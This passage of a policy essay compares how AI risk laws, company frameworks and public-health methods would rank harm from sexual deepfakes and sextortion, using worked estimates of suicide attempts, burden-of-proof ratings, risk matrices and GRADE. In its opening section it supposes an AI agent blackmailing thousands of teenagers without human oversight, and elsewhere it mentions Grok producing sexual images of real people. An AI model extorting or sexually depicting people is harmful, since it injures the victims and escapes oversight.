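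SB 53 would exclude most sexual deepfakes for other reasons too. The conduct it lists does not include making sexual images. The law also covers only the largest models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and much smaller image generators can make a convincing fake nude.

Automated sextortion comes closer to meeting the law's definition, because the listed crimes include extortion by an AI system that acts without meaningful human oversight. If one AI agent blackmailed thousands of teenagers and more than 50 of them were seriously injured, a court might have to decide whether that was a single incident. If a person used AI to write the messages but sent them personally, the law would probably not apply, however many people were harmed.

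The EU Code leaves more room for harm that accumulates. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk partly by effects on public health and fundamental rights that can spread at scale, without requiring a single event. The Code requires companies that sign it to assess the four risks in the table. Its appendix also lists non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material as examples of other risks to consider, but a company has more discretion over whether these amount to systemic risks for its own model. xAI, the company behind Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this list.

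Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue for including harms of this kind in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They criticise company frameworks for concentrating on catastrophic events from advanced capabilities at the expense of present harms and effects that build up over time. Their own list of risks includes "toxicity", which covers child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. They define intolerable risk to include severe harm to human rights as well as public safety.

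This broader definition still needs a threshold, and Raman and colleagues deliberately do not draw red lines. Their most useful advice for harassment is to compare a risk with an appropriate base case, the same comparison used to estimate the share of harm that AI adds. A company whose model produces 10,000 sexual deepfakes might argue that users would have made most of them with another tool. Every company could make the same argument, and together they could cause a large harm without any one of them passing a threshold.

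### Instruments that start from the individual victim

Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should judge the severity of their effects on people by scale (how grave the effect is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediable character (how far victims can be restored to their previous situation). An effect can be severe on one of these grounds alone, according to the UN's guidance.

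A sexual deepfake that circulates at a school could meet two of the criteria, because the harm to the person depicted is grave and hard to undo. The number of victims affects priority, but there is no minimum. A company that applied the test to a thousand cases of self-harm would not need to decide whether they belonged to one incident. However, the Principles are not legally binding and offer no formula for weighing a grave harm to a few people against a lesser harm to many.

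The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 puts legal duties on online services, including social networks and search engines. It defines harm as physical or psychological, so distress counts even without a physical injury. Ofcom, the regulator, expects services to assess each kind of priority illegal content separately, including intimate image abuse, harassment and child sexual abuse. Each assessment considers how likely the content is to appear and how much harm it would do. The British offence of sharing intimate images also covers fake images that appear to show the person.

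Because the assessments are separate, a service cannot use a low risk of terrorism to offset a high risk of intimate image abuse, and no one has to decide how many cases of self-harm are equivalent to one terrorist attack. This avoids the hardest problem in the Delphi study, but Ofcom's assessments therefore cannot show whether society should spend more on preventing deepfakes or on preventing AI-assisted cyberattacks. They also depend on what services know, and a platform may see the reported images but know nothing about the victims' mental health.

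The EU's ban on nudification apps goes further by removing the need to assess severity in each case. The ban is an amendment to the AI Act that also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and the European Commission says it began to apply in December 2026. Regulators can enforce it without showing that an app led to self-harm or counting its victims. The justification is that making sexual images of people without their consent is wrong in itself, so the ban would stand even if the apps had no effect on suicide attempts.

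### The case for each approach

The best argument for thresholds based on large events is the size of the events they are meant to prevent. A one-in-10,000 chance each year of an event that kills a million people means 100 expected deaths a year, about six times the central estimate of 16 additional deaths a year among American teenagers after deepfake abuse. A catastrophe could also overwhelm hospitals and governments, and there might be no chance to learn from it. Sexual deepfakes, by contrast, have already led to new laws and restrictions on tools.

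There is also a practical argument for leaving harassment out of these frameworks. A developer can test before release whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, but not how many people will harm themselves after somebody misuses the model. A fixed number of deaths or injuries also gives companies and courts a reasonably clear rule, whereas "serious harm to wellbeing" could apply to almost any widely used product. Many companies that leave sexual deepfakes out of their catastrophic risk frameworks still prohibit them in their usage rules.

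The argument for starting from the victim is that an injury is no less serious because the other victims were hurt on different days by different people. A threshold that counts fifty deaths in one place but not fifty separate deaths from the same cause will systematically miss harms that are frequent and private. These harms are also happening now, so regulators can measure them and see whether an intervention works. The expected deaths from a hypothetical catastrophe depend on a probability that nobody can check, and changing it from one in 10,000 to one in a million would reduce the estimate from 100 deaths a year to one.

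Both approaches can operate at once because they mostly apply to different companies. A threshold for catastrophic risk constrains the few developers of the most capable models, while rules about image-based abuse constrain app makers, app stores and social networks, which have most of the opportunities to prevent sexual deepfakes. The two overlap when a leading developer puts an image generator inside a social network, as happened with Grok. Such a company could comply fully with a framework for catastrophic risk while its users made sexual images of thousands of people.

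## Ranking the risk when the causal evidence is disputed

Whether sexual deepfakes rank above or below a better-understood risk can depend on how an analyst treats the doubt about causation. In the worked example, 60,000 victims gave a central estimate of about 600 extra suicide attempts, with a range from none to 2,100. Deepfakes would rank above a hypothetical AI risk certain to cause 500 nonfatal injuries, each as grave as a suicide attempt, if the analyst used the central estimate, but below it if the analyst used the low end of the range. The order changes when the corrected odds ratio for attempts passes about 1.23, just below the estimate of 1.28 and well inside its interval of 0.83 to 1.98.

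### Two kinds of tail harm

A tail harm can be a few grave outcomes among very many victims, such as deaths after sextortion, or a single event that harms very many people, such as an engineered pandemic. People often apply an argument that is sound for one kind to the other.

When a single event might kill ten people or ten million, the average harm depends mostly on the largest and rarest events, and past frequencies are a poor guide to it. That is a good reason to plan for the worst case, but it does not apply to deepfakes, because each victim can lose at most one life and most cases are separate. If 2,900 attempts were expected among the 60,000 victims, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 100. The serious uncertainty is about the odds ratio, and having more victims would not reduce it.

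Society's ability to recover is a sensible test for events that could overwhelm hospitals or governments, but not for harms that fall on one person at a time. Society recovers from road deaths, but that does not make them tolerable, and the same is true of deepfakes. Equally, several suicides do not show that deepfakes belong in the same class as pandemics, because the gravity of individual cases is not evidence of scale.

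Some harms have features of both kinds. The people in Grok's sexual images, for example, were separate victims, but one company's decision exposed them all.

The best argument for keeping frontier safety work to mass-casualty risks is that few people can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and hardly anyone would replace them if they moved to other problems. Police, regulators, schools and charities already work on image-based abuse. Raman and colleagues partly support this view. They suggest that it may be best to start with the risks that have the fewest feasible defences, and they note that physical defences against biological weapons are slower and more expensive than software patches.

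This is a reasonable argument for dividing the work, but it does not show that harassment is a small risk, and it depends on someone else having the money and authority to deal with harassment. Developers should still take easy precautions. Saeri and colleagues note that safeguards in the model or system, such as filtering requests and outputs, can in principle reduce many risks at once. A filter that refuses to undress real people would take little time away from testing for weapons risks.

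### The same estimate under five rules

The table applies five decision rules to the worked estimate. The 70% chance and the weight of 100 are invented.

| Rule | Attempts counted for deepfakes | Ranked first, against 500 injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Central figure | 600 | Deepfakes |
| Central figure × 70% chance that the link is causal | 425 | The other risk |
| Cautious lower bound | 0 | The other risk |
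| Upper bound | 2,100 | Deepfakes |
| Central figure, with each death counted as 100 attempts | 870 | Deepfakes |

The central figure of 600 has the advantage of treating overestimates and underestimates alike. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood. Strictly, that means using the average over the whole range rather than the central figure. The average is about 700 because the range extends further above 600 than below it.

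An analyst can multiply the estimated harm by the probability that the link is causal. Deepfakes would then stay first only if that probability were above 82% (500 divided by 608, the unrounded estimate). The 1.28 is already corrected for much of the confounding, and its interval accounts for chance, so lowering the probability for those reasons would discount the estimate twice. The probability should represent only the doubts that remain, such as hidden differences between twins or whether findings about seven types of victimisation apply to deepfakes. The analyst should list those doubts.

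Giving extra weight to irreversible outcomes strengthens the case for ranking deepfakes above a risk that kills nobody. At the UK suicide rate for ages 10 to 19, about 10 of the 60,000 would die by suicide over six years without any harassment, and the central estimate is that harassment adds two or three deaths. Counting each death as 100 attempts lowers the tipping point from 1.23 to about 1.16. The dispute remains, because the extra deaths depend on the same odds ratio as the extra attempts. The weight is also a value judgement, and the analyst must apply it to every risk on the list.

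The tipping point itself moves with the number of victims and with the question the analyst is asking.

| Victims counted, per million adolescents | Odds ratio at which deepfakes cause 500 extra attempts |
|---|---|
| 20,000 (2% targeted) | 1.70 |
| 36,000 (6% targeted, only the 60% that AI adds) | 1.39 |
| 60,000 (6% targeted) | 1.23 |
| 170,000 (17% targeted) | 1.08 |

A ranking of AI risks should usually count only the harm that AI adds. On that basis, the central estimate is 360 attempts and the other risk comes first. Using the slightly higher central ratio of 1.4 from the section on confounding raises the estimate to about 520, and deepfakes come first again. The ranking is not very reliable, because this small change in the ratio reverses it.

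The ranking is more stable when it includes self-harm, for which the evidence is better. A cautious lower bound, calculated from the twin study's interval, is about 1,500 extra people who self-harm among the 60,000 victims. If the twin results apply to deepfakes, anyone who considers a case of self-harm at least a third as serious as one of the 500 injuries would rank deepfakes first or tied for first under all five rules.

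### The burden-of-proof rule

The cautious lower bound is the "burden of proof" estimate from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which is the smallest excess risk consistent with the data. *The Burden of Proof studies* (Zheng, Afshin and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. It pools the studies of a risk and an outcome, adjusts for known weaknesses in study design, and widens the uncertainty range to allow for disagreement between studies. For a harmful exposure, it then takes the 5th percentile of that range. One star means the data are consistent with no association. On this conservative estimate, two stars mean an increase in risk of up to 15%, three stars up to 50%, four up to 85%, and five more than 85%.

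The pairing of smoking with lung cancer received five stars, because smoking roughly doubled the risk even on the conservative reading. Of the 180 pairs, 112 received one or two stars.

Suicide attempts after victimisation would receive no stars. The GBD rates a risk-outcome pair only if its ordinary 95% interval excludes the possibility of no effect, and the twin study's interval for attempts includes it. The 5th percentile is an odds ratio of about 0.89, so the count of attempts under the rule is zero.

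*The health effects associated with physical, sexual and psychological gender-based violence* (Stein, Flor and colleagues, 2025) shows how this affects the assessment of a related harm. The paper pools 40 studies of violence against women and men. Psychological violence was associated with 1.56 times the risk of self-harm (interval 0.94 to 2.61), close to the twin study's corrected figure, and physical violence with 3.17 times the risk (0.99 to 10.12). Each result came from only three studies, and neither received a rating. The policy summary describes the result for psychological violence as "no evidence of association", although the best estimate is a 56% increase in risk.

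Stein and colleagues also report a clear shortage of data on psychological violence. This supports the argument that present harms to women and children go undercounted because they are scattered. Scattered harms attract fewer large studies, small studies produce wide intervals, and a lower-bound rule then scores the harm at zero. No study yet compares deepfake victims with similar non-victims, so the rule would also score the harm from deepfakes at zero, however severe it was.

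The argument is right about the rule, but undercounting affects the number of victims, not the effect on each one. Finding twice as many victims would lower the tipping point from an odds ratio of 1.23 to about 1.11. But if the true odds ratio were 1.0, there would be no extra attempts, however many victims were found. The remedy is to count victims better and fund the missing comparison study, because assuming a large effect to make up for past neglect would be another error.

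Another criticism, from Glenn, Gu and colleagues (2023) in *Concerns about the Burden of Proof studies*, is that the method's ranges are far too wide. For red meat and type 2 diabetes, they calculated a relative risk of 1.24 (interval 1.12 to 1.36) using a standard method that allows for disagreement between studies. The burden-of-proof range was so wide that it included the possibility of no effect, and the link received two stars. Smoking and heart disease received only three, the same as smoking and lower back pain. Glenn and colleagues add that new studies with clear results might hardly change a rating, because the ranges already cover almost every existing study.

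Aravkin, McLaughlin and colleagues (2023), replying for the GBD team, say they designed the approach to fix problems in existing methods, such as the assumption that each additional unit of exposure multiplies the risk by the same amount. That assumption matters for cigarettes or red meat, but less for deepfakes, which most studies would treat as a yes-or-no exposure. The criticism about wide ranges is therefore more important here.

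According to *Global burden and strength of evidence for 88 risk factors*, GBD researchers still calculate the harm attributed to each risk from the standard average estimates, and the lower bound complements them. Zheng and colleagues tell individuals that they can reasonably pay less attention to one-star risks, but warn that policy-makers would be unwise to ignore them. If ten such risks each had a 30% chance of being real, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one was real would be 97%. They also note that a weak risk affecting many people can do more harm than a strong risk affecting few. Ranking deepfakes at zero because of the lower bound therefore goes against the advice of the method's designers.

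### Precaution and overstatement

The upper bound is the natural choice for someone who thinks missing a real harm is much worse than acting on a false one. Raman and colleagues describe a similar choice for AI developers, who can test either the average estimate of added risk or the top of its confidence interval against a threshold. They favour conservative thresholds because data are scarce and some of the harms would be intolerable.

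Ranking by the upper bound, however, places risks higher when the data on them are poor. If the twin study had included half as many people and found the same odds ratio, its interval would have been wider, and the upper figure would have risen from 2,100 to about 2,900 attempts. Deepfakes would look worse only because researchers knew less about them. If every risk were ranked this way, the most speculative would rise to the top. The rule works better for deciding whether a product is safe enough to release, because the developer can respond to a wide interval by collecting more data.

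People also tend to drop the label when they repeat an upper figure, so "up to 2,100" easily becomes "2,100". The concern about panic is strongest here. If a school tells pupils the uncorrected survey figure, that victims of sextortion are 19 times as likely to attempt suicide, a frightened victim may come to see suicide as the expected response. Parents may take away phones, which gives children a reason to hide the abuse. When a lower figure appears later, people who never took the abuse seriously can dismiss all of it.

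These effects are plausible, but the evidence for them is also thin. Research supports the idea that publicised suicides can lead to imitation, but the claim that exaggerated statistics harm deepfake victims is mostly an inference from that research. People who demand strong causal evidence about harassment should apply the same standard here. The concern is a reason to describe the estimate responsibly, not to leave harassment out of a ranking. Understatement also does harm, because a victim whose school considers fake images harmless is less likely to get help.

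### What further research is worth

Research is worth funding when it could change a decision and the wrong decision would have serious consequences. Suppose, unrealistically, that a government could prevent all the harm from either deepfakes or the other risk, but not both. If chance error in the twin study is the only uncertainty, there is about a 57% probability that the odds ratio exceeds 1.23.

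Always choosing deepfakes would prevent about 700 attempts on average. A government that knew the true odds ratio could choose whichever harm was larger, and would prevent about 830 attempts or injuries on average. Knowing the odds ratio would therefore prevent about 130 more cases, or about 13 more if the programme could prevent only a tenth of either harm.

The value of a better estimate depends on how close the competing risk is in size. If the other risk caused 3,000 injuries, almost no plausible odds ratio would put deepfakes first, so a better estimate would barely help with this choice. If it caused 50, deepfakes would probably come first, and a mistake would mean at most 50 more injuries. Research on causation matters most when risks of similar size compete for the same money.

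Distinguishing a true odds ratio of 1.4 from no effect, with an 80% chance of success, would take a study about three and a half times as large as the British twin study. Distinguishing 1.28 from 1.23 would take one about 240 times as large, but that difference hardly matters because it amounts to only about 100 attempts.

Prevalence surveys may be a better use of research funds for ranking. A survey cannot show whether deepfakes cause any attempts, but it can move the tipping point a long way. If a careful survey found that 2% of adolescents were targets, the probability that deepfakes cause more than 500 attempts would fall from 57% to about 10%. If it found 17%, the probability would rise to about 78%. A survey also takes months rather than the years needed for a new twin cohort.

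### Risk matrices and multiplied scores

Many organisations would skip this arithmetic and place each risk in a matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity that gives it a colour or a rating. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed these grids mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can receive the same rating, a fault called range compression. On the scale Saeri and colleagues used, for example, a hundred deaths and 900,000 deaths are both "severe".

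Cox's most serious finding is that matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones tend to be severe. In a simple matrix, likelihood and severity might each run from 0 to 100, with anything over 50 counted as high. A risk is "medium" if one is high and "low" if neither is.

| | Likelihood | Severity | Expected harm | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 40% | 35 | 14 | Low |
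| Risk B | 70% | 5 | 3.5 | Medium |

The matrix ranks B above A, although A's expected harm is four times as large. AI risks broadly follow this pattern, with abusive images common and mass-casualty events rare. A matrix is therefore an especially poor way to compare them.

Multiplying likelihood and severity scores does not rank risks reliably, because the result depends on how the levels are numbered. Suppose an analyst rates both from 1 to 5. A risk with severity 3 and likelihood 4 scores 12, and a risk with severity 5 and likelihood 2 scores 10. The numbers only give the order of the levels, so the analyst could just as legitimately number the severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The first risk would then score 16 and the second 32, which reverses the ranking even though the analyst's judgment of each risk has not changed.

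*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 faults in risk matrices, including neglect of uncertainty, and recommends replacing the matrices with fully quantitative methods. Vei and colleagues instead rank harms by order alone because they consider agreement on numerical measures almost impossible when harms range from mental distress to damaged reputations. Krisper's advice is more useful for deepfakes. The estimate of attempts is very uncertain, but an analyst can state it as a range and see which inputs change the ranking, which isn't possible with only a rank or a colour.

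Disputed causation is particularly hard to place in a risk matrix because it does not clearly belong on either axis. The likelihood axis measures how often a harm happens, whereas a 70% chance that harassment contributes to suicide attempts describes how sure researchers are of the link. If the link is real, harassment contributes to attempts every year, and if it is not, it never does. An analyst who marks the likelihood as "moderate" to express doubt about causation has described a harm that happens occasionally, which neither side of the dispute believes.

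### Keeping certainty apart from severity

Medicine has a well-developed way to avoid this confusion, a system called GRADE that guideline panels use to assess evidence and make recommendations. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) describes the steps. A panel first decides which outcomes are critical and which are merely important. It estimates the effect on each outcome, then rates its confidence in each estimate separately, from high to very low. Five things can lower the rating: flaws in the studies, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision and publication bias. Three others can raise it, including a very large effect. The panel waits until it has made these ratings to decide what to recommend and how strongly.

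GRADE was designed to rate evidence about treatments, so applying it to harassment takes some adaptation. Observational studies start with a low rating, which falls further if their evidence is indirect or imprecise. The ratings below are judgements made on that basis.

| Outcome | Importance | Certainty about the effect of deepfakes | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress, fear, shame | Important | Low to moderate | Victims describe it directly, but few studies measure it |
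| Self-harm | Critical | Low | Twin studies support an effect, but of other kinds of abuse |
| Suicide attempt | Critical | Very low | The evidence is indirect, and the interval includes no effect |
| Death by suicide | Critical | Very low | The estimate is an inference from attempts |
| The 500 invented injuries | Critical | High | By assumption |

Suppose an analyst combines the two columns by scoring each and multiplying the scores. Suicide attempts might score 3 for importance and 1 for certainty, while a trivial but well-documented annoyance would score 1 and 3. Both products are 3, so a reader could not tell the grave harm with weak evidence from the minor harm with strong evidence, although only the first calls for research or precaution.

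Merging these judgements also hides what people disagree about. Two experts might both rate deepfakes "medium", one because they doubt that harassment causes suicide attempts and the other because they give little weight to harm that falls on separate people. A new twin study could change the first expert's mind but not the second's. Schünemann and colleagues write that systems that do not separate these judgements "create confusion". They stress that high confidence does not always justify a strong recommendation and low confidence does not rule one out.

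### Acting on weak evidence

GRADE panels normally avoid strong recommendations when confidence in the evidence is low, but MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* lists five exceptions. In each, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. One exception is a life-threatening situation in which a treatment might save lives at an acceptable cost. For example, the World Health Organization strongly recommended the antiviral drug oseltamivir for avian influenza based on indirect evidence from seasonal flu. Under another exception, a panel may strongly recommend against an option that might cause catastrophic harm, even if the evidence of that harm is weak.

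Apps that undress people in photographs fit the second case well. The possible harm is grave, the apps have almost no benefit, and a ban places little burden on anyone who was not abusing somebody. Scanning everyone's private messages for abusive images resembles a different exception on the list, where the benefit is uncertain and the harm is certain. Millions of people would lose privacy, so a strong recommendation on present evidence would be against scanning.

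This reasoning is older than GRADE. Austin Bradford Hill, the British statistician whose 1965 lecture set out the best-known tests for causation, said he would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence but would want very strong evidence before making people give up foods and habits they enjoy. Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, complain that epidemiologists cite the lecture almost exclusively for its list of tests and overlook his advice to weigh costs and benefits. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* gives the example of an unimportant food additive, which a regulator may ban on weak evidence of harm before causation is established.

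The cost of prevention can matter more than the ranking. Suppose, with invented prices, that removing apps from stores would prevent a fifth of deepfake abuse for $1 million, and that preventing a fifth of the other risk's 500 injuries would cost $100 million. At the central estimate, the first programme would prevent about 120 suicide attempts, at roughly $8,000 each. The second would cost $1 million per injury prevented. The first would still be slightly better value if there were only a 1% chance that the central estimate was right, and otherwise no effect on attempts. It would also spare 12,000 adolescents the abuse itself, which is worth doing whatever the odds ratio for suicide attempts is.

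Some measures are useful whichever side of the causal dispute is right. Baldwin and colleagues conclude that help for victimised adolescents should address their earlier vulnerabilities as well as the victimisation. For example, a school can offer a deepfake victim support with depression and check how things are at home. The young person needs that help whether the image or something else caused the crisis.
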